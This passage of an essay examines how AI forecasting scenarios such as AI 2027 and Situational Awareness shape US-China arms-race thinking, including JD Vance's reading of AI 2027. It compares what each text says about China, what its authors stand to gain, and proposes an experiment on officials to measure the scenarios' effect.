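Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has gone further than anyone in Congress. Arbel and Tokson quote him saying that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This comparison leaves out a joint slowdown, which would reduce both risks.

### What Vance took from AI 2027

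Vice President JD Vance is the most important known reader of any of these stories. In mid-May 2025, Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about *AI 2027* for the New York Times (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). When Douthat interviewed Vance soon afterwards, Vance said he hadn't listened to that podcast but had read "the paper of the guy that you had on".

In the exchange, which Pethokoukis reprints, Vance listed things that worried him about AI, such as the end of cybersecurity, unsafe bank accounts and interference with communications in space. He said "I'm worried about this stuff" and then mentioned the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and brought up the arms race as something Vance had already described. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then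 find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

The critic on LessWrong concluded that if *AI 2027* was meant to make people like Vance take a pause seriously, it had failed completely. A commenter thought it was an immensely good result that a Vice President hadn't dismissed the idea. Both read a lot into a few sentences. Vance mentioned the scenario as a reason to worry about AI, which was its intended effect, and he gave China as the obstacle to a pause, as the fictional committee does. But he had talked about the arms race before the question came, and the interview doesn't show what he thought before he read the scenario. In the story, OpenBrain runs "twin arms races" against China and against American companies, but Vance mentioned only China.

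His answer was also a question, whether China would stop if America did. That is the right question, and a verified slowdown is meant to answer it. *AI 2027* gives a partial answer in its account of chip inspections, but this is easy to miss among the spies and drones. The same group tried again with *AI 2040*, which puts the slowdown in the foreground (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

After reading *AI 2027*, the economic policy writer Pethokoukis opposed a pause in advance and wanted American companies to keep pushing forward. He thought the scenario's slowdown ending would be hard to achieve with so many incentives to race. Though he had absorbed the race framing, he also concluded that the US should start talking to China at once about what each country would do after AGI.

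Other readers dismiss these scenarios entirely. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls *AI 2027* "speculative science fiction", and Rendall and colleagues noted that most officials see superintelligence the same way. Officials who think so are unlikely to start or stop racing because of a scenario.

### Which texts deserve the charge

The four best-known texts differ in what they tell readers about China and in what their authors stand to gain.

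| Text | What China does | What the authors could gain | What readers choose between |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Races hard once it "wakes up" | Returns on a fund that bets on AI | A comfortable American win, a narrow one, or defeat |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Keeps up by copying and smuggling | Weaker Chinese competitors | A long American lead or a short one |
| *AI 2027* | Starts late, steals a model, then asks for a pause | Attention and influence | Racing on, or slowing down and then winning |
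| *AI 2040* | Cheats a little but keeps the deal | Attention and influence | Five plans, two of them joint with China |

The belief and framing forms apply most strongly to *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner told American readers that China was about to race, though there was little sign of it then, and dismissed a treaty as fanciful. He also recommended the response most likely to make China do what he predicted. The interest form fits less well, because he launched his fund only after the essay.

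Anthropic's paper fits the interest and framing forms. It describes only two futures, and the policies it recommends would hurt the company's rivals. The company's distrust of the Chinese government is probably also sincere, because Dario Amodei was making the same argument in 2024.

The interest form of the criticism hardly applies to *AI 2027*, whose authors don't sell AI. The belief form partly applies. *AI 2027* predicts that China will commit to AGI in 2026, which hasn't visibly happened, but its China also repeatedly seeks a way out of the race. The scenario's main weakness is its framing, because the hopeful ending is an American victory and both human attempts at a treaty fail. *AI 2040* mostly corrects this, though everything in it depends on Beijing.

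Most of the record would look the same without these texts. Altman's pitch, Zuckerberg's testimony and the export controls all came before them, and the senators of 2025 didn't need them. The scenarios may have added the belief that the loser loses everything. Few politicians had much reason to believe that about facial recognition or phone networks.

Interviews can't show how much a scenario changes its readers, but an experiment could. A Chinese news article has already cut China out of the *AI 2027* timeline, so one group of officials could read the original and another a translation of that version. Both would estimate how likely China was to keep to a pause and say how many months they would be willing to hold OpenBrain back. If readers of the original thought China much less likely to keep to a pause, that would be the first direct support for the belief form of the charge. If the two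 groups gave the same answers, the critics would do better to focus on the lobbyists.
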